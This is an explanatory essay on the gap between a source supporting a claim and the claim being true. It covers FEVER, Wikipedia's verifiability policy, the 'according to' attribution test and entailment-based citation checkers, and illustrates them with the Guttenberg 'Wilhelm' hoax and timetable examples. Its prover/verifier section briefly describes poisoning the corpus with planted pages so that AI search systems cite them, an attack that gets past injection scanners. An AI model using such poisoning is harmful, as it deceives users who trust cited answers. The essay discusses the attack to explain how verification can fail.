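# Checking Whether Sources Support a Claim and Checking Whether the Claim Is True

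## What a source supports and what is true

Fact-checking means establishing whether a statement about the world is true. Publishers do it before an article goes out, and organisations such as PolitiFact, an American site that rates politicians' statements, do it afterwards. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that a professional may need several hours or days to check one statement. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to automate parts of the work. More recently, chatbots and search assistants built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text) have begun to cite sources in their answers, and other programs check those citations.

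In both kinds of checking, a program usually judges whether a statement follows from a piece of text. A positive result shows that the text supports the statement. Whether the statement is true also depends on whether the text is correct, and often on whether another text that nobody checked would change the conclusion.

### Claims, sources and entailment

A claim is a statement about the world that can be true or false. A source is a document or passage that somebody offers as evidence for a claim. The corpus is the collection of documents from which evidence may come, such as Wikipedia, a company's files or the open web. Retrieval is the automated search that picks passages from the corpus for a claim or question.

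A passage entails a claim when a reader who accepts the passage would conclude that the claim is true. Linguists use a stricter definition, under which one sentence entails another only if there is no possible situation where the first is true and the second false. Computer scientists don't require that certainty. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes the guidelines of an early dataset, which told annotators to accept an inference that is "very probable (but not completely certain)". In one of the survey's examples, the passage reports that a team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries, and the claim is that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults. The annotators marked the claim as entailed, although it isn't under the strict definition, because the team might have interviewed some people twice. In another example, the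 passage describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany, and the claim is that he is a Wimbledon champion. Becker won Wimbledon three times, but the claim is labeled "not entailed" because the passage doesn't support it.

A claim is supported when the passage cited for it entails it, whether or not the passage is true. A support checker is a person or program that judges only this. When a model makes this judgement, the task is usually called natural language inference. Attribution means linking a generated statement to sources that support it, and it has its own formal test, based on the phrase "according to". Reliance is a separate question of whether a model used the source it cites or found the citation after settling on the answer.

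A passage on the right topic can still be too weak to support the claim. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) states that a claim must not go beyond its evidence in certainty, scope, date, numerical precision or the kind of relation it asserts. A preliminary finding that coffee may disturb sleep does not support the claim that coffee causes insomnia.

### How automated fact-checking proceeds

Guo and colleagues describe a pipeline that begins when a person or program chooses a claim worth checking, such as "Over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January." Claims like "water is wet" are not worth checking, and "I woke up at 7 am today" is excluded because nobody can collect evidence on it. The system then retrieves passages that bear on the claim and uses entailment to judge the claim against them, giving a verdict of supported, refuted, or not enough information. Many systems add a short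 justification. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes going beyond justifications to produce whole articles like those a professional fact-checker might publish. Each stage builds on the one before, so any error in the verdict carries over into the article, however well written it is.

Projects often implement only part of this. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what professional fact-checkers need from such tools, cites an analysis which found that only 31% of research papers aiming to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence.

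Guo and colleagues point out that most systems assume some source is trustworthy, such as an encyclopedia or search engine results, and treat whatever they can retrieve from it as evidence. A verdict on a claim's "veracity" then means whether the claim is coherent with that evidence. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because in many cases the systems do not assess the evidence itself. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) also states that its method takes the evidence documents to be factual, so they have to be trustworthy.

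Other papers use "factual" more loosely, to mean supported by the cited source. The instructions printed in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) describe the model as an expert fact-checker evaluating "factual accuracy", but have it give a 1 if the cited page supports the facts and a 0 if it does not. *Nomad* (2026), on a system that explores documents and writes reports, defines "factuality" as support by the cited sources. In Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues' *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, "factuality" instead means truth, and "attribution" means support. Two factuality scores may therefore measure different things, so a reader has to look up how the authors computed each.

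### Four combinations

A claim can be supported or unsupported by its source, and it can be true or false, which makes four cases. Suppose last year's timetable still hangs in a village station. It lists the last train at 23:10 and the last bus at 23:45. This year the railway moved the last train to 22:40, but the bus times stayed the same. Four travellers each make a claim and cite the timetable.

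| Claim | Does the timetable support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The last bus leaves at 23:45 | Yes | Yes |
| The last train leaves at 23:10 | Yes | No |
| The last train leaves at 22:40 | No | Yes |
| The last train leaves at 23:50 | No | No |

A support checker accepts the first two claims and rejects the others. One of the claims it accepts gives the wrong time and would send a traveller to an empty platform. It also rejects the right time, which another traveller had heard from the guard.

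The same thing can happen when a program repairs claims as well as judging them. *SEVA* (2026) gives an example in which the claim mentions 500 participants from 12 countries, while the source mentions 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The program marks the mismatch and proposes changing 12 to 8. With that change, the source supports the claim, but the claim is true only if 8 is the right number. If the 8 was a typo for 12, the fix would replace a true sentence with a false one that the source supports.

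### What a perfect support checker guarantees

Support checkers make mistakes. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark on which even models trained for the task level off near 80% on F1, a score that penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. If a checker never made mistakes, its acceptance of a claim would guarantee that some passage in the corpus entails the claim.

A perfect checker of source support rules out invented references, misread numbers, and claims that go further than their evidence, but it can't establish that a claim is true. Suppose a railway pins up a new timetable and forgets to take down the old one, and the corpus contains both. One lists the last train at 23:10 and the other at 22:40. The checker accepts each time when shown the matching timetable, although they can't both be correct. Some scoring rules also accept a claim without resolving conflicts between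 sources. *Nomad* gives a claim the highest score that any of its cited sources earns, so one supporting citation is enough, whatever the others contain.

A reader learns less from a rejection than from an acceptance. A rejection means that the passages given to the checker do not entail the claim. Retrieval may have missed a passage that does, or there may be no such passage.

Some designers ask for more than one supporting passage. The instructions for the judging model in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reserve "supported" for claims that the cited passages fully establish, and require the model to report conflicting evidence even when repeated or copied passages outnumber it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) grades answers in layers. An answer passes the first layer if its main claims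 have citations to documents that exist and are on topic. Higher layers require two or more independent sources and proper handling of conflicts. Either design should detect the conflict if both timetables are on the wall and among the retrieved passages, but not if only the old one is there.

Measuring support alone is defensible. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking generated text against a source text, deliberately ignores real-world correctness. It argues that judgements of real-world truth depend on the knowledge, values and beliefs of whoever makes them, while comparing two texts is a better-defined task. This seems too strong as a claim about truth, because whether the train leaves at 22:40 does not depend on what anybody believes. But it is a sound reason for choosing the task, since two annotators can compare the same two texts without first agreeing about the world.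 Problems arise when someone reads the resulting score as a measure of truth.

### The two further premises

To get from "some passage entails the claim" to "the claim is true" takes one more premise in some cases and two in others.

Every case needs the premise that the passage is true. Readers can seldom confirm this directly, so they usually have to judge the source's reliability, meaning how likely it is to be right about the kind of claim at issue. Reliability depends on the subject: a railway company is a good source on its own departure times but a poor one on whether its service is the best in the country. The standard pipeline has no step for judging reliability. Schlichtkrull notes in *Attacks by Content* (2025) that automated fact-checking has not traditionally included source criticism, the historian's practice of deciding which documents to trust and how to read them. Ding and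 colleagues report in *Verified Misguidance* (2026) that researchers have studied source quality, but separately from the link between answer and source. They found no benchmark that audits the whole chain, from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

If a passage is true and strictly entails a claim, the claim must be true. If the last bus leaves at 23:45, for example, it leaves before midnight, and no omitted document can make that false. But an omission can still mislead the listener about another claim. Guo and colleagues give the example of "I have never lost a game of chess", which is true of a person who has never played. The listener concludes that the speaker is good at chess, which no one has checked.

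Most sources that support a claim do not guarantee that it is true. A study finds an effect in its own participants, a witness reports what she saw, or a statistic covers certain months. Each can be accurate even if the claim it supports is false. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible, and Koons (2025), in *Defeasible Reasoning*, describes the support it gives as tentative, because additional information can defeat it. Suppose a neighbour truthfully says that the light in a house came on at nine, and a listener concludes that someone was home. If the listener then learns that the light is on a timer, the testimony is still true but no longer supports that conclusion.

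So weaker support needs a second premise, completeness of evidence, meaning that the evidence considered includes whatever would overturn the conclusion. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had a related rule, the Requirement of Total Evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes it as requiring that a scientist's degrees of belief result from the total relevant evidence available to her or her scientific community at the time. Evidence that does not yet exist is not available, so even a conclusion that meets Carnap's standard may later turn out to be wrong.

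A verdict can depend on which evidence a checker includes, as a case that Guo and colleagues reproduce from PolitiFact shows. In a presidential debate in September 2020, Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back nothing. PolitiFact rated this false. The gain under Trump before the pandemic was about 450,000, and the gain under Obama was 916,000 counting from the start of the recovery from the Great Recession. The fact-checkers called that the fairest comparison if one also leaves out the pandemic losses under Trump. A count from Obama's first month in office would include the recession's losses and give a much lower figure. Each count could be taken accurately from the same official series. Judging the claim requires knowing about the other starting points, and a support checker that compares one sentence with one table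 lacks that information.

Completeness is also harder to test than reliability. A verifier can look into a doubtful source's author, owner or record of earlier errors, but can't find missing evidence by inspecting the passage. The verifier can only search for it elsewhere, and has to stop at some point.

### How much an assertion is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on the reliability premise. It is simplest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write C for the claim and A for the event that a source asserts C. Then:

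odds of C after learning A = odds of C before × (probability of A if C is true ÷ probability of A if C is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the source is to assert the claim if the claim is true than if it is false.

If a reader thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true, the odds are 3 to 7. Suppose a newspaper with decent standards would print the claim 60% of the time if it were true (reporters miss some stories) and 5% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12. If the newspaper prints the claim, the reader's odds are multiplied by 12 and become 36 to 7, which is a probability of 36/43, or about 84%.

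Now suppose the page comes from a party with an interest in the claim, such as a company selling the product the page praises, and the company would publish it whether the claim was true or false. Both probabilities are 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 30%. The two pages may match word for word, and the support checker correctly gives the same verdict on both.

Bozza, Taroni and Aitken argue that, for forensic evidence in court, the expert should supply the likelihood ratio and the court should supply the prior odds. A support checker establishes that the page contains the claim, but leaves the reader to supply both numbers.

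Even a small chance that the page comes from the interested party can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose the reader puts that chance at 10%, whether or not the claim is true. The probability of seeing the page is then 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 if the claim is true and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145 if it is false. The likelihood ratio drops from 12 to about 4.4, and the posterior from 84% to about 65%.

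A second source helps only as far as it is independent. If another newspaper with the same record investigated separately and printed the same claim, the two ratios multiply to 144 and the posterior rises to about 98%. If the second newspaper copied the first, its article adds no evidence and the posterior stays at 84%. That is why there are rules against letting copied passages outvote a conflicting one, though a program can apply such a rule only if it can tell who copied whom.

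### The prover and the verifier

So far this section has taken the evidence as given, but often somebody chose it. Computer scientists call the party that presents a claim with evidence the prover, and the party that decides whether to accept the claim the verifier. The terms come from the study of proof systems, where the verifier's method has to work even if the prover is trying to get a false claim accepted. A lobbyist who hands a journalist a folder of studies is a prover. So is a chatbot that returns an answer with citations, whether or not anything in its design pushes it towards a false answer.

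What a dishonest prover can do depends on access to the corpus. A prover who can only choose among existing documents has to rely on selective evidence, which is genuine material chosen to mislead. If every document were true and the verifier accepted only strict entailment, this prover could never get a false claim accepted. If the verifier accepts weaker support, the prover can leave out whatever would defeat the conclusion, and if the corpus contains errors, the prover can cite them. The verifier learns from a citation only that the prover could find a supporting document, not that a randomly chosen source asserts the claim. In a large corpus, such a document may well exist whether the claim is true or false, and the more studies there are on a question, the more likely it is that at least one reached the wrong answer by chance. The likelihood ratio can therefore be close to 1 even when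 the author of each document was honest.

A prover who can add documents has an easier job. A single fabricated page that states the claim outright strictly entails it, so even a perfect support checker will accept the page as support. Ding and colleagues point out that an AI system can in this way cite a real page that it did retrieve, but that somebody planted for it to find. Schlichtkrull calls the general method an attack by content. The attacker leaves false, slanted or incomplete information where the system may find it. Because the attack uses no hidden instructions, defences that scan pages for hidden commands do not catch it.

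If a prover only selects evidence from an existing corpus, a verifier can search that corpus for what the prover left out. If the prover also adds documents, a wider search may return more of the prover's own pages, so the verifier has to find out who wrote them and whether they would have appeared anyway. A prover can't add pages to a fixed copy of an encyclopedia after the copy is made, but it can add them to the open web.

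## FEVER and Wikipedia as the standard of truth

In *FEVER* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues published a dataset for training and testing fact-checking programs against a fixed copy of Wikipedia. FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) contains 185,445 short claims, each labeled by whether Wikipedia supports it, contradicts it, or does neither. Nobody can add pages to a fixed copy, but a program that uses one inherits any mistakes it contains.

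### How annotators made and labelled the claims

FEVER drew sentences at random from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. An annotator received one sentence and wrote claims from it, each stating a single fact about the subject of the page. The annotator also saw the opening sentence of every page that the source sentence linked to. This was a compromise between simple paraphrases, which would have been too easy to check, and claims from the annotator's own knowledge, which might have been impossible to check in Wikipedia. For example, one source sentence lists India's neighbours, and the linked page on China describes it as the world's most populous country, so an annotator could write that India borders the world's most populous country.

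Annotators then altered the claims in six ways. They could rephrase a claim, negate it, make it more specific or more general, or replace part of it with something similar or something quite different. For example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" might become "Barack Obama visited France". Most annotators found negation hard and did little more than add "not", so the researchers redesigned the screen to discourage this.

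In a separate stage, annotators labelled each claim, knowing which page it came from but not which sentence. They chose between Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Info, and for the first two they recorded the sentences that justified the choice. They could use any other Wikipedia page, though the researchers advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim.

The instructions allowed annotators to use common sense but not outside knowledge. An annotator could refute "Colin Firth is a Gemini" by combining his birthday, 10 September, with the dates on the page about the star sign. Wikipedia described Shakira as a Colombian singer, but this was not enough to refute "Shakira is Canadian" because people can hold two citizenships. The researchers wanted that claim labelled Not Enough Info unless a page ruled out Canadian citizenship.

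To find out how far the labels depended on who assigned them, the researchers gave 7,506 of the claims to five annotators each. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the annotators always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict. FEVER's annotators reached 0.6841. In the training data, about 55% of claims are Supported, 20% Refuted and 25% Not Enough Info. If the 7,506 claims had the same mix, chance agreement would be about 40%, and a kappa of 0.6841 would mean two annotators picked the same label about 81% of the time. Thorne and colleagues found this encouraging because an earlier entailment dataset had a kappa of 0.7, and its annotators didn't have to find the evidence themselves.

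The annotators usually chose valid evidence but did not find all of it. For 1% of the claims, expert annotators searched the whole of Wikipedia with no suggested time limit. They confirmed 95.42% of the sentences the ordinary annotators had chosen, but the ordinary annotators had found only 72.36% of the experts' evidence. Many of the omissions were harmless. For example, one expert added 34 sentences for "Akshay Kumar is an actor", mostly entries from lists of his films.

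### One claim from retrieval to verdict

Thorne and colleagues also built a baseline, a simple system for others to improve on. It has three stages, illustrated here with a claim from the paper: "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA."

The program begins with document retrieval. It compares the words and word pairs in the claim with those on every page, gives more weight to rare ones, and keeps the five closest pages. The words "Rodney King riots" should lead it to the page on the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which lists that as another name for them. The verdict also depends on the page about Los Angeles County, but the claim never mentions Los Angeles. The program has to find that page from the words "most populous county", which may also appear on the pages of other counties. In tests, the five pages included everything necessary for 55.30% of the claims that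 needed evidence.

In the next stage, sentence selection, the program ranks the sentences on those five pages by their similarity to the claim and keeps the top five. For this claim, it needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that describes the county as the most populous in the country. After this stage, the program still had complete evidence for 44.22% of the claims.

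Finally, an entailment model takes the claim and the selected sentences as input and assigns a label. One sentence gives the location of the riots, and the other gives the population ranking. The claim follows only from the two together, so the correct label is Supported.

The entailment model needed training examples of Not Enough Info, but annotators had recorded no sentences for those claims. The researchers substituted either a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia or a sentence from the page closest to the claim. The model trained on random sentences did better when given the annotators' own evidence, with 88.00% of labels correct against 80.82%, but worse in the full pipeline. Retrieval returns many sentences that are on topic but neither support nor refute the claim, and a model that has seen only irrelevant sentences as examples of insufficient evidence tends to mistake these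 for support or refutation.

### The FEVER score

For a Supported or Refuted claim, a program earns credit only if it gives the right label and returns a complete set of evidence that the annotators recorded. A program that answers Supported in the Rodney King example but returns only the sentence about the riots earns no credit. For a Not Enough Info claim, the right label is enough. The researchers later called the resulting measure the FEVER score.

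The baseline scored 31.87% on the test set and would have scored 50.91% without the evidence requirement. The test set has equal numbers of the three labels, so a program that always answered Not Enough Info would have scored 33.33%, slightly more than the baseline. Some of the gap between the baseline's two figures came from the annotators' omissions rather than from lucky guesses. The researchers examined 961 of the baseline's failures, and in 21.85% of them it had returned valid evidence that the annotators had missed. Retrieval was still the main weakness, since the baseline had found no correct evidence in 58.27% of the failures.

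Other teams soon did much better. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) report in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* on a July 2018 competition with 23 teams, 19 of which beat the baseline. The winning team, UNC-NLP, scored 64.21%, against 27.45% for the baseline on the same test claims. Even a program with a perfect FEVER score would only match the annotators' reading of Wikipedia as it stood in June 2017.

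### What the labels mean

The FEVER researchers did not use "true" and "false" as labels because, they write, they don't consider Wikipedia the only source worth considering. They warned annotators in the instructions that some of the text might be inaccurate and that checking it was not their job. But the same instructions say that some claims are "true" and some are "fake", and a reader in a hurry is likely to understand the labels Supported and Refuted that way.

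The difference matters when the copy contains an error. In February 2012, some British students edited the Wikipedia article on the electric toaster to credit its invention to Alan MacMasters. A year later, one of them added a separate article about this fictitious inventor. The hoax lasted until July 2022, so the copy from June 2017 presumably includes it. The claim "Alan MacMasters did not invent the electric toaster" is true, but an annotator following the instructions would have had to label it Refuted, even if they knew about the hoax. High agreement between annotators would not reveal the error, since all five would be reading the same false article.

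Pages in the copy can also contradict each other. While checking the baseline's mistakes, Thorne and colleagues found that one page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another ranked it 42nd. A claim that it ranks 41st would be Supported or Refuted depending on which page the annotator opened. Contradictions were rare, though. The baseline found evidence that conflicted with the annotators' evidence in only five of the 961 mistakes, and some of those cases came from confusing two things with similar names.

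Other labels are correct at first and then go out of date. The claim that India borders the world's most populous country is true only while China has more people than India. Its label is based on the 2017 copy of Wikipedia, so it would stay the same even if India overtook China. An annotator can't prevent this by reading more carefully. Research reports that cite old pages have the same problem.

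The label Not Enough Info is meant for claims that nothing in Wikipedia settles, but in practice it often means that an annotator found nothing in a few minutes of searching. After the competition, volunteers and organisers reviewed sentences that the competing programs had returned for 618 claims. Thorne and colleagues report that 87 claims labelled Not Enough Info turned out to have evidence, 44 in favour and 43 against. The reviewers had picked more of the claims that many programs got wrong, so the rate for the whole dataset is probably lower.

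### Why the designers closed the corpus

FEVER's designers had practical reasons for accepting these limits. Earlier researchers had collected claims from fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact, where journalists explain each verdict and name their sources, but those explanations were not in a form that a program could use. One dataset had 12,800 PolitiFact claims, but the programs tested on it classified each claim from its wording and information about the speaker, without using the evidence. A program trained that way might just learn which politicians tend to get bad ratings.

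FEVER lets a scoring program compare the sentences a system returns with those annotators recorded. Thorne and colleagues admit that the recorded evidence is incomplete but argue that it is still useful for automatic scoring during development. They also argue that recording evidence sentence by sentence makes a verdict easier to interpret. For example, a person who doubts the answer about the Rodney King riots can read two sentences and decide whether the answer follows from them.

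A fixed copy also makes the scoring repeatable. If programs worked from the live Wikipedia, an edit could turn a right answer into a wrong one, and two teams that ran their systems a month apart would be tested against different text. Errors in the copy do little harm to comparisons between programs, because every program uses the same copy, but they do harm when someone uses such a program for real questions and presents "Refuted" to the public as "false".

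The designers expected systems built on FEVER to work with other sources too. That is a lot to expect, because FEVER's claims began as Wikipedia sentences and Wikipedia is therefore unusually likely to contain relevant information. It less often has such information for the claims by politicians and advertisers that later datasets collect.

### "Verifiability, not truth"

A FEVER verdict can be no more accurate than the Wikipedia sentences behind it. Volunteer editors write those sentences under Wikipedia's verifiability policy. A 2024 copy of the policy requires them to cite a reliable source that "directly supports" the material for every quotation and for anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. Anyone may remove material that needs a citation and lacks one.

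For years the policy put this more bluntly. The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth* quotes the old opening, "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth". The policy went on to explain that the test was whether readers could check that a reliable source had already published the material, not whether editors believed it.

People were already arguing about the wording in 2008. History News Network's *Wikipedia's epistemological methods* (2008) reports that some read it as a postmodern view in which truth is whatever an authority says, and others as a practical concession to the way Wikipedia works. By October 2011 editors were discussing new wording, and some of their comments survive in Wikipedia's *verifiability rfc* (2011), a request for comment. One supporter of the change had always understood the phrase but thought that other editors were misreading it, or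 exploiting it in disputes. Another called it "the single most idiotic thing about Wikipedia" and wanted veracity among the site's basic principles. Wikipedia's *Verifiable but not false*, an explanatory essay by editors, now treats the sentence as former wording and denies that it ever meant indifference to truth.

There is a good argument for the practical reading. Wikipedia's editors are mostly strangers to one another, and many are anonymous. If one editor claims to know that a statement is true, the others have no way to test that, but they can check whether a named newspaper printed it. The rule replaces a dispute that might never end with a question that anyone with the newspaper can answer. *TRUE* gives much the same reason for comparing two texts instead of checking a text against the facts.

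The rule also keeps out true statements that nobody has published, even when the person making them is in a position to know, and its defenders accept this. In the comments under Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009), a reader complains that editors removed his changes to an article about a member of his family. Another reader replies that the editors were right, since nobody else could verify what he knew.

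Even under the old wording, editors could leave out a published statement that they knew to be wrong, because verifiability "does not guarantee inclusion", according to the same opening paragraph. The phrase "not truth" made this needlessly easy to miss, since it suggests that a published falsehood belongs in an article as much as a published fact does. Verifiability is a minimum requirement, but it is stricter than an ordinary support check because the source has to be reliable as well as supportive. Editors usually judge reliability by the publisher's reputation, though, which doesn't show where the publisher got a particular sentence.

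### The minister's eleventh name

The German politician Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg has ten given names. On 8 February 2009, the day before he was officially appointed economy minister, somebody added an eleventh, "Wilhelm", to his Wikipedia entry. According to The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media*, the culprit later wrote anonymously on a media-criticism site that he had wondered whether anyone would notice one more name in such a long list.

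Nobody did at first. On Monday the tabloid *Bild* printed the name above a front-page headline that asked whether readers would have to remember it. The news site Spiegel Online also ran it in an article about journalists who enjoyed asking the new minister to recite his full name. Other newspapers and broadcasters followed.

Meanwhile, an editor had removed "Wilhelm" from the Wikipedia entry and asked for proof. According to an anonymous account in Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself*, someone then pointed to the Spiegel Online article, which quoted the minister giving his full name with "Wilhelm" in it. Techdirt reports that the false name then went back into the entry, with a press story as its source. The Slashdot account suggests the quotation may have been genuine but that the journalist had looked up the names on Wikipedia while the prank was in place.

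Spiegel Online largely confirmed this. It admitted that its writer had checked the name only on Wikipedia, even though the news agency DPA had sent out the correct version. It blamed time pressure.

The prank and the copying are well documented. The Irish Times' *German political names take long and short routes to power* also reports the edit, and both *Bild* and Spiegel Online published corrections. The claim that the name returned to Wikipedia rests only on Slashdot and Techdirt. Techdirt may have got the story from Slashdot, in which case they count as one source.

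If their account is right, the editor who restored "Wilhelm" had followed the policy, because an article in a well-known publication directly supported the name. The editor who removed it was right, but could object only that the name had no source, which was no longer true. A support checker would also have accepted the wrong name.

Yet the article provided almost no evidence that "Wilhelm" was real. Once the name was in the entry, Spiegel Online would have printed it either way, so the likelihood ratio was about 1. Wikipedia's editors could learn from the article only what their own page had contained on Sunday night.

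The editor who restored the name had no easy way to see this. One Techdirt reader recommends checking every fact in two sources that don't refer to each other. *Bild* and Spiegel Online would probably have passed that test, since newspapers that copy from the same page without mentioning it look independent. Another reader suggests that news sites should link to their sources, as academics cite theirs. A link would have led back to the disputed entry and exposed the problem immediately.

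Dates can help when publishers don't disclose their sources, because a document that existed before a Wikipedia edit can't have copied it. Editors used this test in May 2014, after *The New Yorker* revealed that a student had invented the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and put it into Wikipedia in 2008. On the coati article's discussion page, an editor asked others not to restore the name without a source from before 2008. Someone objected that this was using one press article to disprove another. But *The New Yorker* had traced the name to the person who made it up, while the newspaper that Wikipedia had been citing had repeated it without checking. The same critic added that people online now did call the animal a Brazilian aardvark. This is harder to dismiss, since an animal's common name is whatever people call it, whereas Guttenberg's names don't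 change when newspapers print an extra one.

Applying the date test to a FEVER verdict requires information from outside the dataset. FEVER records the Wikipedia sentence used as evidence, but not the book or newspaper that Wikipedia's editors cited for it, or when they added it.

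## The "according to" test for attribution

FEVER's annotators wrote short claims that readers could understand without context. Language models write longer text, often in conversation, where a sentence like "he was 25 years old" is unclear without the question before it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a test of whether a source supports such sentences. A sentence that passes is called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS).

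### The definition

The test applies directly only to a standalone proposition, which is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was said. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is a standalone proposition. It was false in 2010 and true in 2021, but anyone who knows the date it was said can understand it. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify because the reader can't tell who "he" is, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't qualify because the reader can't tell what time it refers to.

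Let s be a standalone proposition, t the time of speaking, and P the passages that a system cites from its corpus. Then s is attributable to P if

a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s", reading s as of time t.

The generic hearer is an idealised reader who has no prior information about the speaker. The definition doesn't fix the "chosen level of confidence", so two teams can both follow it and still disagree about whether "very probable" is good enough. The system also has to supply P with the sentence. If it cites nothing, the sentence isn't AIS, even if a reader could easily find support for it.

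Sentences in a conversation usually need rewriting before the test can be applied. In the paper's main example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, and the system names "Wonderwall Music" and dates it to November 1968. The user then asks how old he was at the time, and the system answers, "he was 25 years old". The rewritten answer is that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" came out. Linguists call this kind of paraphrase an explicature, which keeps the meaning the sentence had in context but can be understood without that context. The reply "it was 25" has no explicature because nobody can tell what "it" refers to, so it fails the test whatever the source contains. Questions also fail, because nobody can affirm "According to P, have you heard that album?"

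Rewriting a sentence doesn't involve checking it. In some of the paper's versions of the dialogue, the system dates the album to July 2006, more than four years after Harrison died, but the rewritten sentence about his age stays the same.

### Changing one digit

The source in the example, a Wikipedia paragraph, gives Harrison's dates as 25 February 1943 to 29 November 2001 and places his debut solo album in November 1968. It doesn't state his age, so the hearer has to work it out. Harrison turned 25 in February 1968, so he was still 25 that November. The hearer can therefore affirm that, according to the paragraph, he was 25 when the album came out.

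Now suppose somebody changes the birth year in the paragraph from 1943 to 1944. By the same arithmetic, Harrison would have turned 24 in February 1968. A system that answers "he was 24" and cites the paragraph passes the test with a false answer, while a system that gives the true answer, "he was 25", fails.

This follows from the way people use "according to". A traveller who knows that the last train has gone can still correctly say that according to the old timetable it leaves at 23:10. The speaker is claiming only that the timetable gives that time, which can be true even if the timetable is wrong. Similarly, an annotator who knows Harrison's birthday should still pass "he was 24".

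### How people apply the test

Rashkin and colleagues trained nine annotators in Hyderabad, none with a background in linguistics, to judge answers in conversations, news summaries and descriptions of tables. Five annotators judged each text in two stages. Each first read the text without the source and said whether all of it was understandable. Then they saw the source and judged whether it supported everything in the text. The researchers hid the source at first because they had found that annotators were otherwise too forgiving of unclear writing.

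Annotators had to fail a whole text if even one detail was unsupported, if its wording was misleading, or if it left out important context from the source. They could therefore catch some selective quotation from a single document, but they couldn't notice that a different document was missing.

Pairs of annotators agreed on the support question 88 to 92% of the time, depending on the kind of text. Many of the hard cases depended on small details. One passage described the awards of someone identified only as "she" and "Veneman", and three of the five annotators decided that it did not support a claim about Ann Veneman.

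Text written by people often scored worse than text written by programs. Among the news summaries that annotators could understand, 54.1% of those written by journalists passed, compared with 99.4% of those from a program that copies sentences out of the article. One journalist's summary said that the football club Blackpool were bottom of their division, which the article didn't mention. In the conversation data, a human answer correctly dated the musical *Carousel* to 1945, but the passage, which is about Liverpool's supporters, doesn't give the year. Nobody had told these writers to stick to the source, so the low scores don't mean they wrote badly. The test measures whether the source supports the text, so a program that copies an error from a page will outscore a person who corrects it.

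### Leaving truth to a separate measure

Rashkin and colleagues decline to make "absolute judgments" of factuality and write that anyone who wants to evaluate it would also need another measure, such as one of source quality. They treat the source as given and note that the builder of a real system may select sources for their trustworthiness.

There are good reasons to divide the work this way. As *TRUE* argued, comparing two texts is the better-defined task, and the Hyderabad team learned to do it consistently for topics they knew nothing about. The division also helps an engineer find the cause of a mistake. If a system answers "he was 24" from the altered paragraph, the program that wrote the answer worked correctly, and the engineer should look at the corpus. A single score for truth would show only that something had gone wrong. Users can also apply different standards to sources without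 rechecking support. For example, a hospital might accept only clinical guidelines, while a journalist might also accept interviews.

The test's weakness is that somebody still has to check whether the claim is true, and the AIS paper doesn't explain how. Rating each publisher would not be enough, since Wikipedia could deserve a high rating and still have the wrong year on one page.

One study, *EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), measured both support and correctness. In it, 484 experts in 32 fields wrote questions from their own work and then judged the answers of six AI systems sentence by sentence. They rated whether the cited evidence supported each sentence, whether the sentence was correct and whether the source was reliable. In medicine, the evidence didn't fully support about 35% of the sentences, and about 51% came with a source that the experts rated as less than reliable,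 a problem that a support score would miss. For a question about breast cancer, one system had retrieved a comment on a blog.

But the systems' answers were often correct even when their citations were poor. In many fields, the experts rated more than 85% of the sentences as probably or definitely correct.

### Entailment models as judges

Trained annotators are slow. Even late in the project, they took more than four minutes for each judgement of a news summary. Researchers therefore automate the test with an entailment model, like the one in FEVER's baseline. Malaviya and colleagues used such a model from *TRUE* and compared its decisions with their experts'. The model could read only about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so they cut longer evidence down to the two sentences it scored highest.

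The model's reported precision was 0.88, meaning that the experts agreed with 88% of its acceptances. Its recall was only 0.38, meaning that it accepted 38% of the sentences the experts considered fully supported. For every 100 supported sentences, the model would accept 38 and wrongly reject 62. It would also accept about 5 sentences that the experts considered unsupported. An acceptance from this model is therefore good evidence that a sentence is supported, but a rejection is little evidence that it isn't.

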